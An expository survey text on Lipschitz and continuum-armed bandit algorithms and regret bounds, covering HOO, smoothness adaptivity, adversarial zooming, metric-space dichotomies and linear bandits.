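### Searching a tree of regions

The zooming algorithm needs a routine that finds uncovered arms, which is easy on an interval but can be difficult in other spaces. *X-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and colleagues, 2010) avoids this routine with hierarchical optimistic optimization (HOO). The learner chooses a binary tree of regions before the game starts. On the interval, the root can be all of $[0,1]$, its children the two halves, their children the quarters, and so on.

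For every region it has visited, the learner computes an upper estimate of the best mean reward inside:

$$U=\hat\mu+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{N}}+\nu\rho^h .$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average reward from the region, $N$ is the number of visits, $n$ is the current round and $h$ is the depth in the tree. The last term allows for variation in the mean reward within the region. With $L=1$ and repeated halving, $\nu=1$ and $\rho=1/2$. The best arm in a region lies in one of its two children, so the larger of their estimates is a second upper limit. The learner keeps the lower of the two limits as the region's estimate. Starting from the root, it moves repeatedly to the child with the higher estimate until it reaches a region it has never visited, and plays any arm there.

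HOO runs without restarts, but its total computing time grows quadratically with the number of rounds $T$. A truncated version takes only order $T\ln T$ time, but it requires either fixing $T$ in advance or using the doubling trick.

The term $\nu\rho^h$ can describe more than a Lipschitz function. If the seller knows that revenue near its peak falls off like the square of the distance, $\rho=1/4$ is enough. Bubeck and colleagues express such knowledge as a dissimilarity between arms, here the squared distance. Their near-optimality dimension depends on how many disjoint balls of size $r$, measured by the dissimilarity, fit among the arms whose gap is at most a constant times $r$. For the squared distance, both the balls and this set of arms have width of order $\sqrt r$, so the number of balls stays bounded and the dimension is 0.

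The regret is then of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, or about 1,000 for a million customers if we ignore constants and logarithms. The same rate holds in a cube of any dimension if the mean reward has finitely many peaks and falls off around each like a known power of the distance. The improvement over the exponent $3/5$ comes from knowing that power rather than from using a tree, since a zooming algorithm that uses squared distances could exploit the same knowledge.

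### How much regret a particular function causes

The zooming dimension describes the limit as $r$ tends to zero, which may not matter within a given horizon. In the hidden-bump problem, for example, almost all arms have gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest surround a sharp peak. The zooming dimension is 0, but $C$ has to be of order $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ near $T^{-1/3}$, the bound $\sqrt{CT}$ is again of order $T^{2/3}$.

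Potfer and Perchet (2026), in *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit*, give a bound in terms of the whole gap function. Consider a region of volume $v$ in $[0,1]^d$ where the gap is about $\Delta$. It contains about $v/\Delta^d$ cells of width $\Delta$. Ruling out each cell takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls, each of which loses $\Delta$, so the region costs about $v/\Delta^{d+1}$. Adding up all regions gives, up to a factor of order $\ln T$,

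$$R_T\lesssim\int\frac{dx}{\max(\Delta(x),s)^{d+1}},$$

where the integral leaves out the best arms and $s$ is roughly the smallest gap that the learner can resolve in $T$ rounds. Their algorithm works in phases. It samples a mesh of the remaining region, eliminates arms that are clearly worse than the best, and continues with a finer mesh around the survivors.

They also prove a lower bound for learners that achieve the usual worst-case rate on every function. Up to logarithmic factors, this bound matches the part of the integral where the gap is at least about $T^{-1/(d+2)}$. The contribution of arms with smaller gaps has no matching lower bound.

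The new bound is much better than the zooming bound when many arms are exactly optimal. Suppose all prices from 0.40 to 0.60 are equally good and revenue falls linearly on either side. The zooming dimension is 0, which gives regret of order $\sqrt T$. But as the mesh becomes finer, most surviving arms lie on the plateau, where pulls cost nothing. At spacing $s$, only a fraction of order $s$ of the pulls fall outside it, and they lose order $s$ each. With $s$ near $T^{-1/3}$, the regret is of order $s^2T=T^{1/3}$, or 100 instead of 1,000 for a million rounds. In general, if the set of best arms has dimension $d^*$ and the zooming dimension is $d_z$, the exponent is

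$$\frac{d_z+1}{\max(d_z,d^*)+2} .$$

Potfer and Perchet extend their analysis to functions that satisfy only a one-sided Lipschitz condition, with auctions and pricing in mind. Their proof does not apply directly to the zooming algorithm or HOO.

### When the smoothness is unknown

All of these methods require knowing how quickly the mean reward can change. If the learner assumes $L=1$ and uses 100 arms for a million rounds, but the true constant is 10, the regret from rounding can reach 100,000. With 464 arms, the regret from rounding and the regret from learning which arm is best would each be about 21,500. An error can be more harmful in the zooming algorithm, because an index that is too low may keep the learner from ever trying the best region.

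One might hope to learn the smoothness along the way. Statisticians who estimate a function from data can often do this at the cost of a logarithmic factor. Locatelli and Carpentier (2018), in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits*, proved that bandit learners cannot. Suppose that around some best arm $x^*$

$$\mu(x^*)-\mu(x)\le L|x^*-x|^\alpha .$$

A larger exponent $\alpha$ means a flatter peak. This condition only limits how fast the reward falls, so many distant arms may be nearly optimal, and the regret is larger than for the isolated peaks in the HOO example. A learner that knows $\alpha$ and $L$ can choose a suitable mesh and achieve regret of order $T^{(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)}$ for fixed $L$, and no learner can improve on this order.

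The argument against adaptation relies on the fact that a bound on regret limits how much a learner can explore. Let $L=1$, and suppose a learner guarantees regret of at most $B$ on smooth functions.

1. Consider a smooth function with one peak of height $\Delta$ above a wide plateau. Every pull on the plateau loses $\Delta$, so the learner can afford only about $B/\Delta$ of them.
2. Divide the plateau into $K$ cells. Some cell receives at most $B/(\Delta K)$ pulls.
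3. Put a steeper bump of height $2\Delta$ into that cell. With exponent $\alpha$ it fits if $K$ is of order $\Delta^{-1/\alpha}$.
4. Detecting the bump takes about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls. The learner misses it if $\Delta$ is of order $B^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, and then loses at least $\Delta$ in most rounds.

Its regret on the rougher function is therefore of order

$$T\,B^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)} .$$

For example, a learner with $B=10{,}000$ over a million rounds has the best order of regret for Lipschitz functions. For functions with $\alpha=1/2$, the bump in the argument has height about 0.046, and there are about 464 cells. The learner can pull each cell only about 464 times, roughly the number needed to detect the bump. Its regret is of order 46,000, compared with 32,000 if it had known $\alpha$.

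Hadiji determined the best rates possible when the learner knows neither $\alpha$ nor $L$. They form a family with a parameter $m$ between 1/2 and 1, and the exponent for functions with smoothness $\alpha$ is

$$\max\left(m,\ 1-\frac{m\alpha}{\alpha+1}\right).$$

| | $\alpha=1/2$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness known | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
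| Unknown, $m=1/2$ | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Unknown, $m=3/5$ | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Unknown, $m=2/3$ | 0.778 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Each choice of $m$ achieves the known-smoothness rate at one value of $\alpha$ and a worse rate at every other value, so the learner has to decide beforehand which functions matter most.

Hadiji's algorithm, MeDZO, attains all of these rates by moving from a fine mesh to coarser ones. For $m=1/2$ and a million rounds, it starts with 2,048 cells for 2,048 rounds. It then repeatedly halves the number of cells and doubles the length of the phase, which keeps the regret from learning which cells are good about the same in each phase. The mesh eventually becomes too coarse to isolate the peak, so the algorithm adds one extra arm for every earlier phase. Pulling this arm replays a random choice from that phase, so its expected reward is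 that phase's average. A long phase with few cells can therefore do nearly as well per round as the best short phase before it. The constants in the proof are so large that, for Lipschitz functions with $L=1$ and $m=1/2$, the bound falls below the trivial value $T$ only after more than $10^{19}$ rounds.

In $d$ dimensions, the same trade-off holds with $\alpha/d$ in place of $\alpha$. *Smooth Bandit Optimization* (2020) describes a method with an adjustable exponent. The method matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for pairs of smoothness exponents that are at most 1 and lie on either side of the chosen value.

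Hadiji notes that a learner can avoid the penalty for not knowing the function's smoothness if it knows the function's maximum value, since it can then recognise that a low peak is not the best one. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) proves a similar impossibility result for learners that observe some information before each choice, and shows that adaptation becomes possible when the payoff functions are self-similar, which loosely means that their roughness shows at every scale. The penalty also disappears if only the learner's final recommendation counts, because low payoffs during exploration then don't matter.

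### Arbitrary Lipschitz losses

Suppose now that an adversary chooses a new Lipschitz loss function for each round. EXP3 on a uniform mesh still has regret of order $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, up to logarithms, because the rounding argument applies to each loss function separately. Adaptive refinement is harder, since a region with high losses so far may contain the best arm in the end.

Podimata and Slivkins solved this problem in 2021 with adversarial zooming. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (Liu, Chen and Huang, 2026) builds on their method, which combines EXP3 with a tree of cubes. The learner draws an active cube according to exponential weights, with some uniform exploration, and plays a random point in it. For each cube, it keeps a running total of uncertainty that grows faster when the cube's probability is low. Once this total, divided by the number of rounds, falls below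 the cube's diameter, the learner splits the cube into $2^d$ smaller ones and shares its weight equally among them.

The regret again has exponent $(d_z+1)/(d_z+2)$, but the zooming dimension is defined differently. An arm's gap at time $t$ is now the average amount per round by which the best arm over the first $t$ rounds has outperformed it. An arm counts as nearly optimal at scale $\varepsilon$ if its gap was at most of order $\varepsilon\ln T$ at some time after about $1/(9\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. This includes arms whose gap was small for a while but later grew, because the learner has already refined the mesh around them.

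Podimata and Slivkins's bound includes a factor of $(\ln T)^5$, which is about 500,000 for a million rounds. The newer bound has a factor of only $\ln T$, or about 14, but the learner has to know $d_z$ in advance.

Krichene and colleagues had asked whether continuous exponential weights could work with bandit feedback without an explicit mesh or cover. EXP3's loss estimate divides by the chosen arm's probability, which is zero here, and dividing by the density instead would produce an infinitely narrow spike at the chosen point. Héliou and colleagues spread the spike evenly over a ball of radius $\delta$ around that point. The resulting estimate is biased by up to order $L\delta$, and its variance is of order $\delta^{-n}$ in $n$ dimensions. Their algorithm, bandit dual averaging, shrinks the radius over time and mixes in some uniform exploration. With $\delta$ and the share of exploration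 both proportional to $t^{-1/(n+3)}$, the regret is of order

$$T^{\frac{n+2}{n+3}} .$$

On an interval, the exponent in the regret bound is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for EXP3 on a mesh. Over a million rounds, the bounds are about 32,000 and 10,000, again ignoring constants. In ten dimensions, they differ by only about 9 per cent over the same number of rounds. Héliou and colleagues conjecture that dropping the explicit exploration can lower the exponent to $(n+1)/(n+2)$.

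Their method also guarantees low regret against the best arm in each round when the losses change slowly. If $V_T$ is the total change, as defined for full feedback, the bound is of order $T^{(n+3)/(n+4)}V_T^{1/(n+4)}$. On an interval ($n=1$), with a million rounds and a total change of 10, this is about 100,000, or 0.1 per round.

### Delayed rewards

Rewards may also arrive late, as when a shop learns only after a week whether a customer has kept a purchase. Liu, Kang and Lee analysed random delays earlier in 2026, and Liu and colleagues then allowed arbitrary delays that don't depend on the learner's choices. If $D$ is the sum of all delays, they add regret of order $\sqrt D$, up to logarithms, for both random and adversarial rewards. When each of a million rewards arrives 100 rounds late, $D$ is about $10^8$ and $\sqrt D$ is about 10,000, the same order as the regret from learning an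 unknown Lipschitz function on an interval.

For random rewards, the learner samples each region until it has received enough observations, then discards the poor regions and divides the rest. When rewards arrive late, it makes unnecessary pulls while it waits. The total delay an adversary needs to cause a given number of these pulls in one phase grows almost as fast as the square of that number, so a total delay of $D$ causes at most about $\sqrt{D\ln D}$ extra pulls. The learner needs to know $D$ only when rewards are adversarial.

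## Countable and uncountable sets in metric spaces

With finitely many arms, regret on any fixed stochastic problem grows only like $\ln T$, whereas on an interval of arms with Lipschitz mean rewards it can grow like $T^{2/3}$. In *Sharp Dichotomies for Regret Minimization in Metric Spaces*, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2008) found that the change in rate depends on whether the set of arms is still countable after one adds its missing limit points. Some infinite sets are therefore almost as easy as finite ones.

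The arms are the points of a metric space whose distances the learner knows, and the mean reward is a Lipschitz function with constant 1. Under full feedback, the environment draws a whole reward function from a fixed distribution in each round, and the learner may look up its value at any finite number of points. Only the mean has to be Lipschitz, so a single draw may be discontinuous. Rewards of different arms in the same round may depend on each other. If they were always independent, a learner could average the rewards of many arms close to a limit point and learn the mean reward at that point in one round.

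The completion of a space adds the limit of every sequence whose points get arbitrarily close to one another. For example, the completion of the rational numbers in $[0,1]$ is the whole interval. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish three cases for infinite spaces.

- If the completion is compact and countable, a learner can keep bandit regret below any chosen rate that outgrows $\ln T$. With full feedback, regret stays bounded.
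- If the completion is compact and uncountable, no learner can guarantee a rate slower than $\sqrt T$, even with full feedback.
- If the completion is not compact, no learner can guarantee any fixed sublinear rate, even with full feedback.

### Constants that depend on the problem

A learner achieves a rate $f$ in this sense if its regret is at most $C f(T)$ for every $T$, where the constant $C$ may depend on the reward distribution. The problem stays fixed as the horizon $T$ grows, whereas minimax regret allows a different problem for each $T$.

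Bounded regret is therefore compatible with the lower bound of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for $N$ experts, just as logarithmic regret is compatible with the lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ arms. For every horizon $T$, some problems have a gap near $\sqrt{\ln N/T}$, which is too small for the learner to find the best expert within $T$ rounds, but on each fixed problem regret eventually stops growing.

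A lower bound in this sense requires a single problem on which the learner's regret is large at infinitely many times. Kleinberg and Slivkins point out that a different hard problem for each horizon is not enough.

### Five spaces

| Arms | Completion | Bandit regret | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and all $1/k$ | compact, countable | any rate above $\ln T$ | bounded |
| Rationals in $[0,1]$ | $[0,1]$ | exponent 2/3 | exponent 1/2 |
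| Cantor set | compact, uncountable | exponent 0.62 | exponent 1/2 |
| $[0,1]$ | compact, uncountable | exponent 2/3 | exponent 1/2 |
| Integers at mutual distance 1 | not compact | no fixed sublinear rate | no fixed sublinear rate |

The points $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ cluster near 0, and covering them at scale $r$ takes order $r^{-1/2}$ sets, so their covering dimension is 1/2. The hidden-bump argument from the previous section then shows that, for any horizon $T$, some reward function forces regret of order $T^{3/5}$, which is about 4,000 over a million rounds. If the reward function stays fixed as $T$ grows, however, regret eventually grows only slightly faster than $\ln T$.

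The rates for the rationals in an interval are the same as for the whole interval, even though the rationals are countable. A Lipschitz function on the rationals extends to the whole interval, and the learner can replace any real number with a rational so close that the payoff barely changes.

To build the Cantor set, one removes the middle third of $[0,1]$, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After $n$ steps there are $2^n$ pieces of length $3^{-n}$, so the covering dimension is $d=\ln 2/\ln 3\approx0.63$, and $(d+1)/(d+2)\approx0.62$.

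When every two distinct integers are at distance 1, the Lipschitz condition allows their mean rewards to differ by up to 1, which is no restriction if rewards lie in $[0,1]$.

### A best arm hidden in a tree of balls

A perfect set is a non-empty set in which every point is a limit of other points of the set. The Cantor–Bendixson theorem implies that every uncountable compact metric space contains a perfect subset. The proof of the $\sqrt T$ lower bound uses problem instances whose best arm lies in this subset, at a point unknown to the algorithm.

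1. Any ball around a point of the perfect subset contains another of its points, so two much smaller, disjoint balls fit inside, one around each of two points. Repeating this gives a binary tree of balls, and each infinite path down the tree closes in on a single point.
2. The environment picks a path at random. In every round it gives each ball in the tree a random sign, and raises or lowers the reward function on that ball by an amount proportional to its radius. Off the path, both signs are equally likely. For the ball at level $i$ of the path, a plus has probability $(1+\delta_i)/2$.
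3. The learner needs about $1/\delta_i^2$ rounds to tell which of two sibling balls at level $i$ lies on the path. Until then it often chooses the wrong one, which loses order $r_i\delta_i$ per round, where $r_i$ is the radius.
4. After $T=1/\delta_i^2$ rounds, the regret is of order $r_i\delta_iT=r_i\sqrt T$.

The radius $r_i$ shrinks with depth, but the environment can choose $\delta_i$ after $r_i$. For any rate $g$ slower than $\sqrt T$, it makes $\delta_i$ so small that $r_i\sqrt T$ is far larger than $g(T)$ by the time the learner can tell the two balls apart. With probability 1, the learner fails in this way at infinitely many levels of a random path, so it also fails infinitely often on at least one fixed path.

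The random signs assigned off the path matter only under full feedback. Without them, the reward function would vary only on a series of nested rings, and a learner who saw the function once could identify the best arm at their centre.

### Settling on one arm

A countable compact space has no perfect subset, and its points admit a topological well-ordering, in which every non-empty subset has a first element and some ball around each point contains no later points. For the set of 0 and all $1/k$, one such ordering is $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ followed by 0. An ordering that starts with 0 would fail because later points would be arbitrarily close to it.

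(A footnote in the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues extends this to all countable metric spaces, which is wrong. The rationals have no such ordering, since their first element would have to be isolated. The theorems don't depend on the footnote.)

Several arms may share the highest mean reward. The learner looks for the one that comes last in the ordering, $x^*$, which exists because the space is compact. All later arms are then worse than $x^*$ by at least some fixed amount.

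1. It chooses $k$ points such that small balls around them cover the space.
2. It samples each point $n$ times and discards those whose average is clearly below another's.
3. Of all the arms in the remaining balls, it selects the one that comes last in the ordering.

Once the balls and the sampling errors are small enough, the remaining balls contain $x^*$ but no later arm, so the learner selects exactly $x^*$. For example, if 0 is the best arm, the ball around it contains infinitely many points $1/k$, but 0 comes after all of them in the ordering. If 1/5 is the only best arm, the learner eventually eliminates the balls near 0. On an interval, a learner can only narrow down where the best arm is.

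With full feedback, the learner sees samples from every arm without having to play it, so regret comes only from early mistakes and rare later ones, and its expected total is bounded. Observing one arm besides the one played in each round is enough for this. Under bandit feedback, each search takes up to $kn$ pulls. The number of samples $n$ has to grow faster than $\ln T$ to make errors rare and vanishingly small, and $k$ has to grow because the learner doesn't know how small the balls must be. Both $n/\ln T$ and $k$ can grow as slowly as the learner likes. The algorithm repeats the search in phases of $4, 16, 256, 65{,}536, \dots$ rounds, each the square of the one before, so the earlier searches add little to the total.

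This result is purely asymptotic. If the target rate is $(\ln T)^2$, the parameters in the proof don't allow any point to be discarded until a phase lasts more than about $e^{4096}$ rounds, because before then the threshold for discarding a point is larger than 1, the biggest possible difference between two averages.

No learner can achieve regret of order $\ln T$ on an infinite space. Suppose arm 0 is the best and the mean reward falls slowly with distance from it, so that arm $1/k$ has a gap of order $1/k$. As in the Lai-Robbins argument, the learner must pull arms near $1/k$ on the order of $k^2\ln T$ times to rule out that one of them is better than arm 0. These pulls add regret of order $k\ln T$. This bound holds for every $k$, so regret eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of $\ln T$.

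An "algorithm" in these theorems is any measurable rule, possibly randomised, that maps the history of observations to the next arm, with no limit on computing time. To implement the search, Kleinberg and colleagues use two oracles, one that returns a set of covering points and one that returns the last arm in a given collection of balls. The second oracle is unnecessary if repeatedly removing all isolated points empties the space in finitely many steps. For example, this takes two steps for the set consisting of 0 and all $1/k$.

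### Spaces that are not compact

In a compact metric space, finitely many balls of any given radius cover all the arms. A learner can therefore run a finite-arm algorithm on the centers of these balls and shrink the radius slowly enough to keep regret sublinear. The regret rate depends on how fast the covering numbers grow as the radius shrinks.

If the completion is not compact, the space contains infinitely many disjoint balls of some fixed radius, and the environment can hide good arms among them. On the integers, the construction divides the arms into finite blocks. Block $k$ has $4^{t_k}$ arms, where $t_k$ is a number of rounds that the environment chooses. One arm in the block always gives reward $1-r_k$, with $r_k=2^{-k-2}$. Every other arm gives $1-r_k$ or $r_k$ with equal probability.

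With full feedback, the learner can rule out about half of the remaining candidates in each round. In a block with $t_k=10$, there are about a million arms, and after ten rounds about 1,000 ordinary ones have never yielded the low reward, so the learner has almost no chance of picking the special arm by then. The special arms in earlier blocks are easier to find, but they all yield at least $r_k$ less than the supremum of 1. The regret after $t_k$ rounds is therefore at least of order $r_kt_k$. For any sublinear rate $g$, the environment can choose $t_k$ large enough to make this exceed $k\,g(t_k)$.

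With full feedback, the construction depends on the fact that no arm attains the supremum. A learner with unequal starting weights on the integers has regret of order $\sqrt T$ against each integer, as in the earlier result for countable lists of experts, so its regret would be sublinear if one integer were the best.

The theorem also leaves open whether regret per round can tend to zero at a rate that depends on the problem. On the integers it can, because a learner can slowly add new arms to the ones it tries. Stoltz, Bubeck and Munos (2011), in *Pure exploration in finitely-armed and continuous-armed bandits*, prove that this is possible for all continuous mean rewards exactly when the space is separable, meaning that some countable subset comes arbitrarily close to every point. An uncountable set of arms at mutual distance 1 is not separable. The Lipschitz condition again imposes no restriction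 on such a set, so the environment can hide one good arm among uncountably many, as in the earlier example.

Compactness also matters in contextual bandits, where the learner sees information called the context before each choice. *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (2023) studies which sequences of contexts allow regret per round to vanish against every fixed policy. For finitely many actions, bandit feedback does not reduce the set of such sequences. The same holds for infinitely many actions if rewards are uniformly continuous and the action space is totally bounded, which means its completion is compact. *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) extends the result for totally bounded spaces to adversarial rewards.

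### Optimal rates with bandit feedback

| Completion of the space | A learner can achieve | No learner can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | $\ln T$ | any slower rate |
| Compact, countably infinite | any rate faster than $\ln T$ | $\ln T$ |
| Compact, uncountable, $d=0$ | $T^\gamma$ for every $\gamma>\frac12$ | any rate slower than $\sqrt T$ |
| Compact, $0<d<\infty$ | $T^\gamma$ for every $\gamma>\frac{d+1}{d+2}$ | $T^\gamma$ for any $\gamma<\frac{d+1}{d+2}$ |
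| Compact, $d=\infty$ | some sublinear rate | $T^\gamma$ for any $\gamma<1$ |
| Not compact | $T$ | any fixed sublinear rate |

Here $d$ is the max-min-covering dimension, which can be smaller than the covering dimension. For a subset $Y$ of the space, take the smallest covering dimension of any non-empty part $U$ that is open within $Y$. The max-min-covering dimension is the largest value this can have for any $Y$:

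$$d=\sup_{Y\subset X}\ \inf_{U\subset Y}\ \mathrm{COV}(U).$$

The lower bound requires this definition because the tree of balls now needs many branches at every level. If a ball has $r^{-d}$ children of radius $r$, finding the right child takes about $r^{-d}/r^2$ pulls, and each pull of a wrong one loses order $r$. With $T=r^{-(d+2)}$, the regret is of order $rT=T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. The tree can continue to all depths only if every part of $Y$, however small, has room for that many balls. The set of 0 and all $1/k$ has covering dimension 1/2 because its points crowd together near 0, but each of its nonempty subsets contains an isolated point, so its max-min-covering dimension is 0.

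Crowding at one point can also make a uniform mesh wasteful in an uncountable space. An example is an infinite tree with $4^i$ nodes at level $i$, whose arms are the infinite paths from the root. Two paths that separate at level $i$ are at distance $2^{-i}$. Each level has one exceptional node with a huge number of children, and all other nodes have two. The exceptional nodes form a single path. The covering dimension is 2, but any region that stays away from the exceptional path has dimension 1. The max-min-covering dimension is therefore 1, and the best regret exponent is 2/3, compared with 3/4 for a uniform mesh. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret is 10,000 instead of about 32,000.

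The zooming algorithm can do badly here if the exceptional path is the best arm, because it has to activate too many arms nearby. Kleinberg and colleagues limit how many arms it may activate in each region. If the best arm lies elsewhere, the algorithm eventually stops refining around the exceptional path anyway. General spaces may require a sequence of nested regions, sometimes one too long to index with whole numbers. In each phase, their algorithm guesses which region contains a best arm, and almost surely every guess after finitely many phases is right.

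In their 2008 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues had no matching lower bound for $d=0$. The distinction between countable and uncountable completions settled this case.

### Optimal rates with full feedback

With full feedback, the learner tests all the children of a ball at once, in time that grows only logarithmically with their number. All spaces of finite covering dimension therefore allow regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, and only much larger spaces require a higher exponent of $T$. The log-covering dimension is the smallest $b$ such that, for every $r$, on the order of $2^{r^{-b}}$ sets of diameter $r$ cover the space. Replacing the covering dimension with the log-covering dimension in the formula above gives the max-min-log-covering dimension.

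| Completion of the space | A learner can achieve | No learner can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, countable | bounded regret | |
| Compact, uncountable, finite covering dimension | $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms | any slower rate |
| Compact, uncountable, max-min-log-covering dimension $b<\infty$ | $T^\gamma$ for every $\gamma>\frac{b+1}{b+2}$ | any rate slower than $\sqrt T$, or $T^\gamma$ for any $\gamma<\frac{b-1}{b}$ |
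| Compact, $b=\infty$ | some sublinear rate | $T^\gamma$ for any $\gamma<1$ |
| Not compact | $T$ | any fixed sublinear rate |

The row for finite $b$ gives only a range for the best exponent. The range is 1/2 to 2/3 for $b=1$ and 2/3 to 4/5 for $b=3$, and it narrows to 0.90 to 0.92 for $b=10$. The 2018 revision of the paper still lists the characterisation as incomplete for this reason.

The upper bound uses a mesh of spacing $r$ with about $2^{r^{-b}}$ points. After $T$ rounds, the learner knows all their mean rewards to within about $\sqrt{r^{-b}/T}$. This error equals $r$ when $r=T^{-1/(b+2)}$, which gives regret of order $rT=T^{(b+1)/(b+2)}$. In the lower bound, a ball has $2^{r^{-b}}$ children of radius $r$, so the learner needs order $r^{-b}$ rounds to find the right one and incurs regret of order $r$ in each. With $T=r^{-b}$, the total regret is of order $T^{(b-1)/b}$.

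The gap closes if every reward function the environment draws is Lipschitz, not just the mean reward function. The estimation errors at two neighbouring points are then nearly equal, so the learner can compare nearby points more precisely than distant ones. The best exponent becomes the larger of 1/2 and $(b-1)/b$.

Probability distributions form a natural space of this size. Suppose each option is a distribution of goods over a three-dimensional cube, and the distance between two options is the smallest average distance the goods must move to turn one into the other. This space has infinite covering dimension, but its log-covering dimension is 3. A learner with full feedback can therefore get arbitrarily close to the exponent 4/5, or to 2/3 if every reward function drawn is Lipschitz.

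## Linear, convex and kernel structure

Under a Lipschitz condition, an arm's reward gives information only about nearby arms, so a learner has to search a continuous set region by region, and its regret grows like $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions. If the learner knows that rewards are linear or losses are convex, observations at one point also constrain the function far away. Regret then grows like $\sqrt T$ in every dimension, and $d$ affects only the factor multiplying $\sqrt T$.

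### Linear rewards

Suppose the share of customers who buy falls linearly with the price, as it does when the most each customer will pay is uniformly distributed on an unknown interval. If 70 per cent buy at 0.40 and 30 per cent at 0.80, the share at price $p$ is $1.1-p$ and the average revenue is $p(1.1-p)$. The seller can therefore work out that the best price is 0.55 without having posted it.

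In a linear bandit, each arm is a vector $x$ in $d$ dimensions with mean reward $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, where $\theta$ is unknown. In the pricing example, the revenue has the form $ap-bp^2$, so $x=(p,-p^2)$ and $\theta=(a,b)$. For simplicity, let $\theta$ and all arms have length at most 1 and let rewards lie in an interval of length 1.

The learner estimates $\theta$ by least squares with a small penalty $|\theta|^2$. Call the estimate before round $t$ $\hat\theta_t$, and let

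$$V_t=I+\sum_{s<t}x_sx_s^\top,\qquad \|x\|_t=\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1}x}.$$

The matrix $V_t$ records how often the learner has explored each direction, and $\|x\|_t$ is small if past arms together determine the reward of $x$ well. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $\theta$ lies in the confidence ellipsoid

$$(\theta'-\hat\theta_t)^\top V_t(\theta'-\hat\theta_t)\le\beta^2,\qquad \beta=1+\tfrac12\sqrt{d\ln(1+T/d)+2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

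in every round. The learner plays the arm that has the highest mean reward under any $\theta'$ in the ellipsoid, which is the arm with the highest index $\langle\hat\theta_t,x\rangle+\beta\|x\|_t$. If the arms are $d$ perpendicular unit vectors, $\|x\|_t$ is $1/\sqrt{1+N(x)}$, where $N(x)$ counts the pulls of $x$, and the rule is close to UCB1.

1. As for UCB1, the chosen arm's index is at least the best arm's mean reward, and exceeds its own mean by at most $2\beta\|x_t\|_t$. This limits the regret in round $t$.
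2. Playing $x_t$ multiplies the determinant of $V_t$ by $1+\|x_t\|_t^2$. An arm with an uncertain reward therefore increases the determinant a lot.
3. The determinant cannot exceed $(1+T/d)^d$, because the eigenvalues of the final matrix add up to at most $d+T$. Since $z\le2\ln(1+z)$ for $z$ between 0 and 1, the squares $\|x_t\|_t^2$ add up to at most $2d\ln(1+T/d)$.
4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the regret is at most
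$$2\beta\sqrt{2dT\ln(1+T/d)},$$
which is of order $d\sqrt T\ln T$.

The bound does not depend on the number of arms. In two dimensions, with $\delta=0.01$ and a million rounds, it is about 57,600. The bound for EXP3 on a mesh of 100 prices was about 40,300 over the same horizon, so the better exponent gives a smaller bound only in longer games.

No learner can guarantee regret of lower order than $d\sqrt T$ in general. Let the arms be the points of the cube $[-1,1]^d$, and let every coordinate of $\theta$ be $1/\sqrt T$ or $-1/\sqrt T$. Changing one sign changes the mean reward by at most $2/\sqrt T$ per round, which is too little to detect reliably in $T$ rounds if the noise is of order 1. The learner therefore gets a constant fraction of the $d$ signs wrong, and each wrong sign adds about $1/\sqrt T$ to the regret per round. *The Price of Hidden Curvature* (Rajaraman and Han, 2026) notes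 that the same order is optimal on the unit ball, up to logarithmic factors.

The eluder dimension, due to Russo and Van Roy, extends this argument to other classes of reward functions. In the definition given by Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026) in *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, an arm is $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier arms if two functions in the class differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at that arm, although their squared differences at the earlier arms sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$. The dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every arm is $\varepsilon'$-independent of its predecessors, for some common $\varepsilon' \ge \varepsilon$. Regret is of order $\sqrt{T\,D\ln N}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $D$ is this dimension and $N$ is a covering number of the class, both at scale $1/T^2$.

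For linear functions, $D$ and $\ln N$ are both of order $d$ up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is again of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. For Lipschitz functions on an interval, $D$ is at least of order $1/\varepsilon$, since two functions can agree at all earlier arms and still differ by $\varepsilon$ a short distance away. The bound is therefore useless at scale $\varepsilon = 1/T^2$, where $D$ is at least of order $T^2$.

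### An error in the linear model

Suppose the mean reward is $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ plus an error of at most $\varepsilon$ that depends on the arm. The errors shift the estimated reward of $x$ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt t\,\|x\|_t$, so a learner that knows $\varepsilon$ can add $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ to $\beta$. The rest of the proof goes through, and the regret bound grows by

$$2\varepsilon T\left(1+\sqrt{2d\ln(1+T/d)}\right).$$

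The error therefore adds regret of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round, up to logarithms, and this amount does not shrink as the learner collects more data. In two dimensions over a million rounds, an error of 0.01 adds as much as 0.16 per round. A learner that ignores the error fares worse in one respect, because its ellipsoid keeps shrinking around an estimate that may be wrong.

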